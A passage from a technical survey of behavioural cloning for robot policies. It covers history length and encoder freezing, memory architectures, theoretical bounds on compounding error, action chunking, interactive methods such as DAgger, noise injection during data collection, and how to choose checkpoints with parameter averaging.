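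The three groups disagree about freezing the image encoder. Torne and colleagues regard it as a way to save time without hurting performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it lowered the password score from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing, alone or together with predicting past actions, was part of why the recipe worked, except on the pushing task with a return.

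These results may be compatible. Freezing the encoder leaves fewer ways to fit accidental details of long histories, which helps when data are scarce, but a frozen encoder can discard information that matters only later. Sobol Mark and colleagues took their encoder from a policy that saw only the current observation, and such a policy doesn't need to record which button the robot has just pressed. Torne and colleagues' encoder had at least learned from two frames.

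The disagreement also affects the comparison on real robots, because Sobol Mark and colleagues tested past-token prediction without freezing the encoder. If freezing contributes to the method's success, as Agarwal and colleagues report, the average of 31.8 per cent may underestimate how well the full method performs.

### Training with several context lengths

A policy can come to depend on the context length used in training. In the simulated kitchen tasks of *WorldToken* (2026), policies trained with a context length of 10 succeeded less often when they received a shorter history in rollouts. Policies trained with the shorter length from the start avoided much of that loss. Among policies trained and tested at lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10, those with a length of 5 succeeded most often, although the error in predicting the expert's actions kept falling up to 10.

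Agarwal and colleagues instead trained one policy on many context lengths. At each training update, the program draws a length m at random and gives the policy only the last m observations. They tried two schedules:

- With random sprinkling, the policy receives the full context in 80 per cent of updates and a shorter one, chosen at random, in the rest.
- With the progressive schedule, it starts with the shortest context and longer ones join over the first half of training, after which random sprinkling takes over.

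With half the usual data, the progressive schedule improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best policy with a fixed long context, depending on the task. The resulting long-context policies matched the best short-context ones. The schedule worked best when the policy predicted only a few past actions. When there was enough data for a plain window to work well, combining random sprinkling with prediction of all past actions worked better.

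Short contexts contain fewer accidental details for the policy to fit, so they probably let it learn to handle objects before it has to deal with long histories. Shortening the context resembles blanking out past observations at random, which reduced the reward in most of Wen and colleagues' tasks. But here the policy always keeps an unbroken run of the most recent observations, so it can still detect motion unless the context is a single observation.

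In the junction task, training on shorter contexts would teach the policy to walk and to turn, but only the full context could teach it which way to turn. Mixing context lengths would therefore not remove a plateau caused by the search for the lamp, and could prolong it if full contexts are rare.

### Learned summaries of the past

State-space models can use the whole episode with little computation. *MTIL* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two simulated two-arm tasks of about 400 steps, transferring a cube and inserting one part into another. With a window of 10 steps, the Mamba policy succeeded in 92 per cent of transfers and 56 per cent of insertions. With the full history, these rates rose to 100 and 84 per cent. Results with windows of 20 and 50 steps did not differ significantly from those with 10, so only the much longer history helped. A summary of the whole episode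 may also indicate how much time has passed, which could account for part of the gain.

Guan and colleagues compared Mamba with a transformer as the history encoder on six long simulated tasks:

| Encoder | 10 steps | 20 steps | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 68.0 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| Mamba | 53.0 | 60.0 | 71.3 |

At full history, Mamba encoded the past in 1.97 milliseconds and the transformer in 3.61, and Mamba used less than half the memory. Mamba's advantage in success rate is less certain. Its best result was 71.3 per cent, against 68.0 for the transformer. With 100 episodes per task, that 3.3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, not counting variation between training runs.

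The differences were larger on a real robot. Over three tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for DP3. DP3 is an earlier diffusion policy that uses the same kind of observations but no long history. It also has a different network and training loss, so the longer history may not account for the whole difference. The largest gain, from 15 to 85 per cent, was on a task in which the robot had to tap a target exactly three times.

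Dashora and colleagues combine a learned summary with the idea of keyframes. Vision-language models label the demonstrations in advance, marking important events and the small image patches that show them. A transformer then learns to compress the history into a single vector, the workspace token, from which a second network must reconstruct the marked patches. They then freeze the transformer and train a diffusion policy on a short sequence of these tokens. The policy needs no vision-language model during rollouts.

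They tested the workspace policy on three simulated tasks and one real one, and compared it with their own version of the keyframe method. The workspace policy succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time on average, and the keyframe policy 66.8 per cent. In the fastest version of each policy, choosing the next chunk of actions took 49 milliseconds with the workspace token, about 200 with keyframes and 41 with a plain diffusion policy.

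The difference in success surprised them, because the labels also came from keyframes. One likely reason is that a keyframe policy is sensitive to exactly which frame it receives. Even with perfect keyframes in both training and rollouts, it sometimes failed. Shifting the keyframes in the training data by a moderate random amount improved it considerably, but shifting them too far made it worse. The workspace token changes gradually around an event, so small differences in timing matter less. The improvement from moderate shifts supports the coverage argument, since they add variety to the histories without adding demonstrations.

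The workspace encoder also used pretrained image features, while the plain policies used an ordinary convolutional network, so some of its advantage over them may come from better visual features. Dashora and colleagues did not compare the encoder with language memory.

Tests designed to compare kinds of memory are recent. *RoboMME* (2026) adds memory to short-context policies pretrained on many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on one task, so their conclusions about data and architecture may not apply to pretrained models.

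### Varying coverage and architecture separately

The coverage and architecture explanations are hard to separate because most experiments change the number of demonstrations without controlling their variety. A hundred more good demonstrations give the network more examples of each movement and also add some new histories, so an improvement could come from either.

A decisive experiment would therefore keep the number of demonstrations fixed and change how varied their histories are. In the junction task, half the demonstrations could include a few wasted steps before the expert continues correctly. The training loss would exclude those steps, so the policy would be trained on late arrivals at the junction without learning to waste time.

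Several groups already broaden their data in similar ways. *RoboTTT* (2026) trains with the robot's whole trajectory as context, including its mistakes, but computes the loss only on human corrections. *Short-to-Long Distillation* adds noise while a short-context policy generates training data for a long-context one. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) goes further and collects data for variety of behaviour rather than expert performance.

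The experiment would test this change with every combination of data amount and architecture, using the same image features and similar numbers of parameters throughout. Two kinds of demonstrations, three amounts of data, three architectures and five seeds would require 90 training runs per task, so two tasks would take about as many runs as Agarwal and colleagues' whole study. The experiment would also vary whether the encoder is frozen and whether the model predicts past actions, at least on a smaller scale. The number of actions executed between predictions would need tuning for each context length, because Zeng and colleagues found that the best number depends on that length.

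The tasks should include one where manipulation is easy but remembering is hard, and one where the reverse is true. Each rollout would need separate scores for manipulation and memory, and a test of whether the task state can still be decoded from the policy's features after a failed grasp.

If coverage is the main problem, varied demonstrations should help every architecture far more than the same number of uniform ones. If architecture is the main problem, a good network should do well even when trained on uniform demonstrations, and a poor one should still fail when trained on varied ones. Alternatively, a better architecture may need less variety in the data to reach the same success rate, in which case the difference between architectures would be large with uniform demonstrations and small with varied ones.

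## How errors compound when the policy acts

A policy's own mistakes lead it to histories that the demonstrations do not cover. The standard estimate of how much this worsens performance is a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, and its derivation takes a few lines.

### What the first mistake can cost

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the policy earns one point for each step it gets right, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. On the expert's inputs, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy has followed the expert exactly, so this error rate applies. Afterwards it may receive inputs that no demonstration contains, where training does not limit its errors, so in the worst case it earns no more points.

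The probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most tε, so the expected loss is at most

Σ_{t=1…T} tε = ε · T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues give a more general form, in which the loss is at most of order R·T·ε when the total reward cannot exceed R. They note that an environment with only three states is enough to reach this limit.

With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the bound is 50.5 lost steps. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a policy that never recovers from a mistake loses 100 − Σ_{t=1…100} 0.99^t steps on average, or about 37. A policy with the same error rate on the demonstrations that undoes each mistake at once loses only 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

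Recovering from errors matters more in longer episodes. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, lengthening the episode from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected loss from 4.9 to 18.8 steps if the policy never recovers, and from 0.1 to 0.2 steps if it recovers at once.

Most tasks lie somewhere between these extremes. A policy can recover from an error only if the environment allows it and the policy has learned how. It cannot learn this from an expert who never makes errors.

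### Mistakes that stay in the input

If a memoryless policy makes a mistake and then returns to a familiar state, its input is familiar again. A policy with context length k still has the mistake in its input for about k more steps, and a policy that receives the full history has it there until the episode ends. To recover, a policy with memory must therefore both return to a familiar state and act correctly on a history that contains an error.

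Suppose the policy undoes every mistake at once, but its error rate rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent whenever its input contains an earlier mistake. The memoryless policy still makes one mistake in 100 steps on average. The policy with the full history makes about eight, because on average 37 of the 100 steps come after its first mistake. The password-entering policies failed in a similar way when they miscounted on their own histories.

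One can measure this effect without a rollout if the correct action is known. In the junction task, this would mean inserting a wasted step into a held-out demonstration and checking whether the policy still turns in the direction the lamp showed.

### Why longer episodes need not be harder

The classical bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues bounded the error that remains after training on n demonstrations, and reached a much more favourable conclusion about long episodes.

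They compare whole trajectories instead of single actions. Let P be the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces and P_E the distribution that the expert produces. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

D² = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √P_E(τ))²

where τ runs over all possible trajectories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. For a deterministic expert, the theorem is

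expected loss ≤ 4R · D²

Minimising the negative log-likelihood makes D² small. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Combining the two results gives

expected loss ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend explicitly on episode length. For example, with a million candidate policies, a total reward of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.1, whether each demonstration lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

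The proof has four steps:

1. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the expert would choose different actions at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, so the loss is at most R·ρ.
2. It makes no difference which of them acts. The probability of agreement throughout is a sum over trajectories, and each term multiplies the environment's probabilities by π(a_t | h_t) · π_E(a_t | h_t) at every step. Exchanging π and π_E leaves this product unchanged.
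3. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D².
4. The negative log-likelihood is a maximum-likelihood objective for whole trajectories, so its minimiser has a D² that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The second step removes the covariate shift. The policy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so until then the disagreement rate is the same on demonstrations as in rollouts.

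This is consistent with the calculation with 37 lost steps. An error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps means the policy disagrees with the expert at some point in 63 per cent of episodes. For ρ to stay the same in longer episodes, the error rate per step has to fall. The theorem shows that it will if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, because a longer demonstration then supplies more examples for those parameters.

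If each step has its own parameters, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with T even when the total reward is bounded, and with T² when every step can earn a point. If the steps share parameters and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T.

The theorem still holds if training stops c nats per demonstration above the minimum loss, but the bound rises by an amount of order R·c. The theorem uses the total excess loss over a demonstration, not the average per step, so a policy that has not learned to use the lamp in the junction task has an excess of ln 2 however long the corridor is.

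The guarantee is weaker for human experts because they act partly at random. The loss then generally falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a point, some problems need a number of demonstrations that grows with T², even when the learner can query the expert during training.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the loss of reward hardly depended on episode length. In the Atari game Beamrider, the loss fell slightly in longer episodes, perhaps because each demonstration then contained more data.

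A third task, in which a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, did get harder with length. The paper attributes this to the rule becoming more complex, and the size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew. In all these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

The "state" in the theorem can be the learner's full history, so the result applies under partial observability as long as the expert acted on that same history and the learner's policy class includes the expert's policy.

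### When a short context excludes the expert

A limited context length can violate this last condition. In the junction task, no policy with a context length below 50 reproduces the expert, so the expert is not in the learner's class, which statisticians call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the resulting error from the errors due to imperfect optimisation and limited data, because neither better training nor more demonstrations can remove it.

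Missing information can do much more damage when it matters at every step than in the junction task, where it affects only one guess. Suppose a sign at the start tells a robot to hold down either the left or the right pedal for the next 100 steps, and in 99 per cent of demonstrations the sign points left. A policy that cannot remember the sign maximises the log-likelihood by matching the overall frequencies, so it presses the right pedal with probability 0.01 at every step. It completes only 36 per cent of episodes without a mistake. A policy that always pressed the left pedal would complete 99 per cent, but its log-loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the expert's right-pedal presses.

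The failure grows with the length of the episode. With 10 steps, the cloned policy would succeed 90 per cent of the time, while always pressing left would still succeed 99 per cent of the time. (Taking the most probable action at each step would fix this example, but it would also leave the robot at the drawer waiting forever.)

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this is a general weakness of the log-loss. One cause of misspecification they name is using a memoryless policy to model an expert whose actions depend on history. Even with unlimited data, the policy that minimises the log-loss can be at a squared Hellinger distance of order η·T from the expert, up to a constant maximum, when some policy in the class is within η.

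The paper also shows that any method that fits each step in turn, using a separate loss for each, has the same worst-case factor of T. The example used to prove this is extreme, because the best policy in the class is only 2^(−T) away from the expert, so it is weak evidence about typical tasks. A method that compares the likelihoods of whole trajectories avoids the factor but requires an impractical search. For one simple family of models, the paper proves under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do very much better than a factor of T.

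This is a reason to give policies with memory a context long enough to include everything the expert used, at least where the data allow it. A longer context enlarges the policy class, which raises ln|Π| in the first bound, but it can remove an error that would persist with any number of demonstrations.

### Small deviations in continuous control

These results compare probabilities of exact actions, which makes sense for a choice between left and right. A robot arm's commands are real numbers, and a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. Two deterministic policies whose commands always differ, even very slightly, are as far apart as possible by the Hellinger measure, but for a robot it matters more whether small differences stay small.

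Let x be the robot's deviation from the expert's path. Suppose that the system removes a tenth of any deviation by itself, and that the policy adds a correction u:

x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + u_t

The expert lets deviations die out on their own, so its correction u is always zero. The deviation x is also zero throughout the demonstrations, so the learner might acquire the rule u = 0.2x, which has no error on them. In a rollout, this rule raises the factor multiplying the deviation at each step from 0.9 to 1.1, and a deviation of one millimetre grows to 13.8 metres after 100 steps.

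Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that compounding error can be unavoidable even in systems that are exponentially stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Exponential stability means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In some of these systems, the rollout error of every smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds the best achievable error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations.

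The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, so copying either expert risks destabilising the system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained with squared error drifted steadily away from the expert's path. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions helped further. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

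How badly errors can compound depends on the assumptions. If the system itself can be unstable, then on some problems errors grow exponentially for every method that learns from demonstrations alone, whatever kind of policy it uses. If the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path, plain cloning avoids most of this growth, because the data then include the expert's responses to deviations.

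Lazzati and colleagues reach a similar exponential result with a simpler argument. They assume that the next state changes by no more than the sum of the changes in the current state and the action, and that the policy's action changes by no more than the state does. A deviation of d in the state can then change the action by d, so the next state can deviate by up to 2d. Over T steps, an initial error can grow by a factor of 2^T.

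How quickly errors grow depends heavily on how the robot receives its commands. If each command is a target position that the arm reaches almost exactly, the next state depends mainly on the command, so old deviations disappear and the error grows on the order of T².

### Why action chunks help

A policy that executes a chunk of k actions chooses them all from one observation, so it cannot react to its own deviations until the chunk ends. Under Lazzati and colleagues' assumptions, each action adds at most d to the deviation, which grows from d to at most (k + 1)d over the chunk. If the policy chose each action from a new observation, the deviation could grow to 2^k · d over the same k steps. For k = 10, the factors are 11 and 1,024. Over an episode of T steps, the deviation of the chunked policy grows in the worst case by a factor of (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy predicts the later actions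 in a chunk as accurately as the first.

They prove the same upper bound for a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation k steps old. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as a memoryless policy, so making fewer decisions cannot explain its advantage. They argue that older observations are safer inputs because errors have had less time to build up in them.

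The experiments compared these policies on simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best chunk length or delay on each set of tasks. "Random delay" means that the policy picks the age of its observation at random at every step. The last column gives results for a combination of several chunked policies trained from different random starting points.

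| Tasks | Memoryless | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay | Ensemble of chunked policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero-90, a delayed policy did better than a chunked one. Part of the gain over the memoryless policy comes from reproducing human pauses, which an older observation helps to predict. On Tool Hang, however, the delayed policy improved only about half as much as the chunked one.

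Lazzati and colleagues explain the remainder as an ensemble effect. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. Executing chunks uses all these predictions in turn, whereas a fixed delay uses only one. Random delays also use them all, but without executing any chunk, and recovered most of the difference. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays did at least as well as chunks, while a fixed delay generally did worse.

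Real ensembles clearly help, particularly on Transport, but it is less clear that chunks work for the same reason. Ensembles usually help because averaging cancels out individual errors, yet averaging the predictions from different delays gave only 42.2 per cent on Tool Hang, less than a single fixed delay. Random switching may help in another way, such as by making the policy less likely to repeat the same error at every step.

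Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, offer an explanation based on stability. The policy does not react to new observations while a chunk runs, so a stable system has time to reduce the deviation on its own. They prove that, with long enough chunks, the error in rollouts is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, however long the episode. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the model of the system implied by its predictions.

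The earlier example shows why the chunk has to be long enough. Suppose the policy observes a deviation x and plans the corrections 0.2x, 0.18x, 0.162x and so on, each a tenth smaller than the last because the predicted deviation shrinks. After ℓ steps, the true deviation is 0.9^(ℓ−1) · (0.9 + 0.2ℓ) · x.

| Actions executed per chunk | Change in the deviation per chunk | Change over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
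| 1 | × 1.10 | × 13,781 |
| 5 | × 1.25 | × 82 |
| 20 | × 0.66 | × 0.13 |

In this example, the deviation shrinks only if the chunk has at least 13 actions. Executing whole chunks is one way to avoid overreacting, and delay is another. If the policy always uses the correction it planned seven steps earlier, it adds about 0.096 times an old deviation at each step, while the system removes 0.1 times the current one, so the system is stable.

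To separate the effects of stability from those of human habits, Zhang and colleagues generated demonstrations of Tool Hang with a deterministic program that acted on the full current state. The demonstrations had no human pauses, and there was no hidden information to remember, but executing somewhat longer chunks still greatly improved the success rate. Training the policy to predict more actions had much less effect than executing more of them.

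Action chunks performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but not on the Tool Hang task. One proposed explanation is the type of control. In Tool Hang, the policy commands positions of the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller corrects deviations between commands. HalfCheetah has no such controller.

The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Lazzati and colleagues accept that stability contributes but found that other effects also matter, and Zhang and colleagues accept that chunks also help with pauses. Control speed matters too. Lazzati and colleagues' main experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps per second, but at 50 to 60 steps per second a delayed policy could not replace chunks. Treating each group of five actions as a single action improved the delayed policy considerably.

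Under either explanation, chunks do not replace long memory. In the junction task, a policy that executes chunks of 20 actions still chooses the turn from an observation of the dark corridor. Only a chunk that ran from the lamp to the turn would succeed, and the robot would then walk for 49 steps without using a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues leave open how to combine a full history with the advantages of chunks.

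### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

The most direct response to compounding errors is to collect labels where the policy actually goes. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, does this in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it and record what it observes.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken at each step.
4. Add these labels to the data, train again and repeat.

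When the expert labels trajectories generated by a policy with memory, the training histories include the policy's own mistakes. In the junction task, the policy would sometimes arrive at the junction late, and the expert would still label the turn according to the lamp. The rule "turn as the observation 49 steps ago showed" would then be wrong on some training examples, so training could correct it.

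The labels are harder to collect when the expert also relies on memory. An expert who sees only single frames from the rollout cannot say which way to turn at the junction or whether a pause has lasted long enough, so they need to see the episode from the beginning. As the tiger example showed, an expert who sees information hidden from the policy may also never label an information-gathering action as correct.

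The theoretical case for DAgger depends on recoverability, μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. With a deterministic expert and n labelled episodes, DAgger's loss is at most of order μ·T·ln|Π|/n. The old bound for cloning was of order R·T·ln|Π|/n, so DAgger seemed much better whenever mistakes were easy to repair. But the newer bound for cloning with log-loss is of order R·ln|Π|/n. If every step can give a reward of 1 and μ is 1, the two methods have the same guarantee. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the log-loss cloning bound across all policy classes that contain the expert.

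DAgger can have other kinds of advantages over cloning. In one two-step example, the expert chooses its first action by a very complicated random rule, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair in only a few episodes.

Interaction becomes more important when the learner cannot copy the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes and can find out which are serious only by acting. For example, a robot without a sense of touch may be able to bring a peg close to a hole, as the expert does, but not insert it.

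Their method learns a reward from the demonstrations and improves the policy by trial and error against that reward. To save time, each attempt starts from a recorded state instead of the beginning of the task. Starting only from the expert's states can waste effort, because the learner may be unable to reach them or to continue from them as the expert would. They prove that including starting states that the learner's best available policy would visit helps, and suggest finding these states in suboptimal demonstrations or recordings of robot play.

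In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) make the advantage more precise by distinguishing the expert's policy from its value function, which gives the expected total reward if the agent takes a given action and the expert then takes over. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if two routes are equally good and the expert chooses between them by an elaborate rule, an agent imitating the policy has to learn that rule, but the value function is the same for both routes.

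The OVI algorithm learns the policy one step of the episode at a time. It runs the steps already learned, queries the expert for actions at the states it reaches, and then searches for a policy that would compare well with the expert under every candidate value function. Because the earlier steps stay fixed, the policy trains on the same states it will reach in rollouts.

OVI needs only a class of functions that includes the expert's value function. The paper proves that, under this assumption, no method using demonstrations alone can succeed in general unless the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. However, the number of expert queries in OVI's guarantee grows with T⁵ when the total reward is bounded, so doubling the episode length multiplies that number by about 32.

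In experiments with 50 random seeds, the expert was a network with 64-unit layers, and the learners used progressively smaller networks. OVI outperformed behavioural cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest gains for the smallest networks.

These learners had too little capacity, but they observed the full state. A learner whose input no longer includes the lamp can represent neither the expert's policy nor its value function, because both the expert's action and the value of turning left depend on the lamp. OVI's guarantee therefore does not apply.

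### Noise and corrections during collection

Asking an expert to label rollouts is laborious, and letting an untrained policy control a robot can be dangerous. An alternative is to disturb the expert during demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to each action the robot executes, but recording the action the expert intended.

In the example with x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + u_t, noise would push the robot off the path, and the data would include states there in which the expert adds no correction. The false rule u = 0.2x would no longer fit the data. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but a formula provided their labels, whereas here the expert does.

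The label has to be the intended action because the policy would otherwise learn the noise too. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved performance. Some demonstrations should also remain free of noise. If all of them are noisy, the data shift away from the expert's normal path, which leaves an error that depends on the size of the noise.

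If half of the demonstrations are noisy, and under conditions on smoothness and on the expert's ability to recover, the rollout error is provably at most of order T times the error on the training distribution. This bound holds even when the system is unstable without the expert, a case in which action chunking fails. Plain random noise is enough because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most information about those directions.

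In HalfCheetah experiments, adding noise during a single round of data collection worked about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that adapts the noise to the policy's errors. On the Humanoid task, it was more reliable than either. However, uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks.

For a policy with memory, the history should contain the actions the robot executed, while the label remains the intended action. In the junction task, noise in the executed actions would supply the late arrivals that ordinary demonstrations lack. Noise of a few millimetres in a robot arm's movements teaches the policy to bring the gripper back into line, but it may never produce other histories that matter, such as those in which the robot has dropped an object or already searched an empty drawer.

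Human corrections can supply these cases. A person watches the policy, takes control when it goes wrong, and brings the task back on course. The recording contains the policy's mistake in the history and a real recovery after it. Unlike DAgger's labels, the person's actions are executed, so the recording also shows whether the recovery worked. Training should leave the policy's mistaken actions out of the loss but keep them in the input, as *RoboTTT* does.

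The timing of an operator's intervention determines what the policy can learn from it. If the operator takes over just before a failed grasp, the policy can learn to avoid the failure, but not what to do after one. If the operator waits until the gripper has closed on nothing, the history contains the failure and the policy can learn to try again.

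## Choosing a checkpoint when success swings but the loss does not

Training saves many copies of a policy's parameters, called checkpoints. The usual practice in machine learning is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. In behavioural cloning, this can select a policy that performs badly, because success in rollouts can change sharply between checkpoints with almost identical losses.

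In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied these swings in five simulated movement tasks, mainly the walking task Walker2d. They made cloning as easy as they could. The expert was a network that always took the same action in the same state, and only the starting position in the simulator was random. They trained on 900 of the expert's 1,000 demonstrations, each 1,000 steps long. The standard imitator was a larger network than the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

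The held-out loss fell smoothly while the reward in rollouts fluctuated. In one stretch of training, the policy was tested after every update. The average reward moved by more than half of its maximum, while the loss moved by less than 1 per cent of its range. Every version of the policy started from the same 20 initial conditions, so the swings did not come from easier or harder starts.

Researchers tried 278 variations of the training set-up to find the cause of the swings in success. The swings continued even with fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Neither changing the size of the network nor taking standard precautions against overfitting solved the problem.

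These policies received the full state, so this effect does not require partial observability. Some of them were transformers that also received the past 32 steps. Their rewards swung more than those of the ordinary networks at the standard size but less at some smaller sizes, so the results do not show that history itself makes the problem worse.

### How gradient noise turns into a fall

Block and colleagues call the effect gradient variance amplification. Their explanation has four steps:

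1. Each update uses a small random batch of examples (32 here), so its gradient differs a little from the gradient over all the data. The parameters keep moving around near a good solution instead of settling.
2. Near a minimum, the loss grows only with the square of the distance from it, so these movements hardly affect the loss.
3. In a rollout, the resulting small differences in the actions can compound enormously over 1,000 steps.
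4. Some parameter settings near the solution enlarge deviations and others damp them. Training wanders between the two kinds, so the robot may walk at one checkpoint and fall at the next.

The earlier one-dimensional system, x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + u_t, shows how small the change in the policy can be. Suppose the policy has learned u = kx, and gradient noise moves k between 0.09 and 0.11. A deviation then changes by a factor of 0.99 or 1.01 at each step. After 1,000 steps, a one-millimetre deviation has either practically vanished or grown to 21 metres. On a held-out example with a one-millimetre deviation, the two policies' errors are 0.09 and 0.11 millimetres.

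This explanation is a hypothesis, but reducing the gradient noise did reduce the swings, as it predicts. The size of the effect depends on the task. Rewards hardly swung on Humanoid, and a separate check on a simulated quadcopter found no problem.

### Averaging, decay and larger batches

The most effective remedy was to run an average of the parameters from many updates instead of the latest ones. If θ_t are the parameters after update t, the averaged parameters θ̃_t follow

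θ̃_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t) · θ̃_t + γ_t · θ_{t+1}

This exponential moving average (EMA) covers roughly the last 1,000 updates when γ = 0.001. Training continues from θ_t, so averaging does not slow it down.

The table shows how far the average reward ranged across checkpoints in the middle half of training on Walker2d, as a fraction of the expert's reward. Each figure is the median of three seeds.

| Training | Ordinary network | Transformer |
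|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited fresh data | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Batches 16 times as large | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Steepest learning-rate decay | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Three seeds are few for such a variable quantity, but averaging had the smallest range in both columns.

Learning-rate decay makes the updates smaller as training goes on, so the noise moves the parameters less. The standard runs already lowered the rate steadily to zero, and their swings shrank towards the end. Faster decay steadies the policy earlier but also slows its learning from then on. A batch 16 times as large cuts the random error in the gradient to a quarter, but each update needs 16 times the computation. Averaging the parameters needs only one more copy of them and a little arithmetic.

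Block and colleagues give a simple model of why averaging works. A policy has one parameter, the loss is half its squared distance from the best value, and the reward collapses if the distance exceeds a limit. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 0.1. The parameter then varies around the best value with a standard deviation of 0.23, and about 66 per cent of checkpoints exceed the limit. Averaging with γ = 0.001 reduces the standard deviation to 0.022, and fewer than one checkpoint in 100,000 exceeds the limit.

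Averaging also helped with fewer demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and a constant learning rate, it raised the ordinary network's final reward from 0.60 to 0.85. With only 10, the reward rose just from 0.26 to 0.28, so averaging cannot replace missing data. The average also has to be updated often. Updating it only once every 100 steps gave a final reward of about 0.2.

An average also lags behind the current parameters, a problem that *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) addresses.

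Later robotics results are mixed. *CleanDiffuser* (2024), a software library for diffusion models in decision making, reports that averaging over more updates improved performance during training, made it steadier, and reduced the decline that sometimes occurs late in training. However, Cowling found no benefit from averaging on the real ball-and-basket task for diffusion policies trained on trimmed demonstrations. Runs with averaging succeeded in 15 of 40 rollouts and runs without it in 31 of 80. In two runs that saved both versions, the averaged parameters succeeded in 6 of 20 rollouts and the final ones in 8 of 20. The learning rate in these runs fell almost to zero, which keeps the averaged and final parameters close together, so averaging could make little difference.

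None of these experiments used a task that requires memory. In the junction task, averaging should steady a policy that has already learned to use the lamp. It should not help a policy still on a plateau, because none of the policies in the average can use the lamp yet.

### Why held-out loss picks badly

Even without gradient noise, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can perform poorly. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that the best checkpoints on the Square task succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time on average over three seeds, while those with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time. On the Transport task, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 per cent. The loss was lowest fairly early in training and success peaked much later, and using a larger validation set did not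 help.

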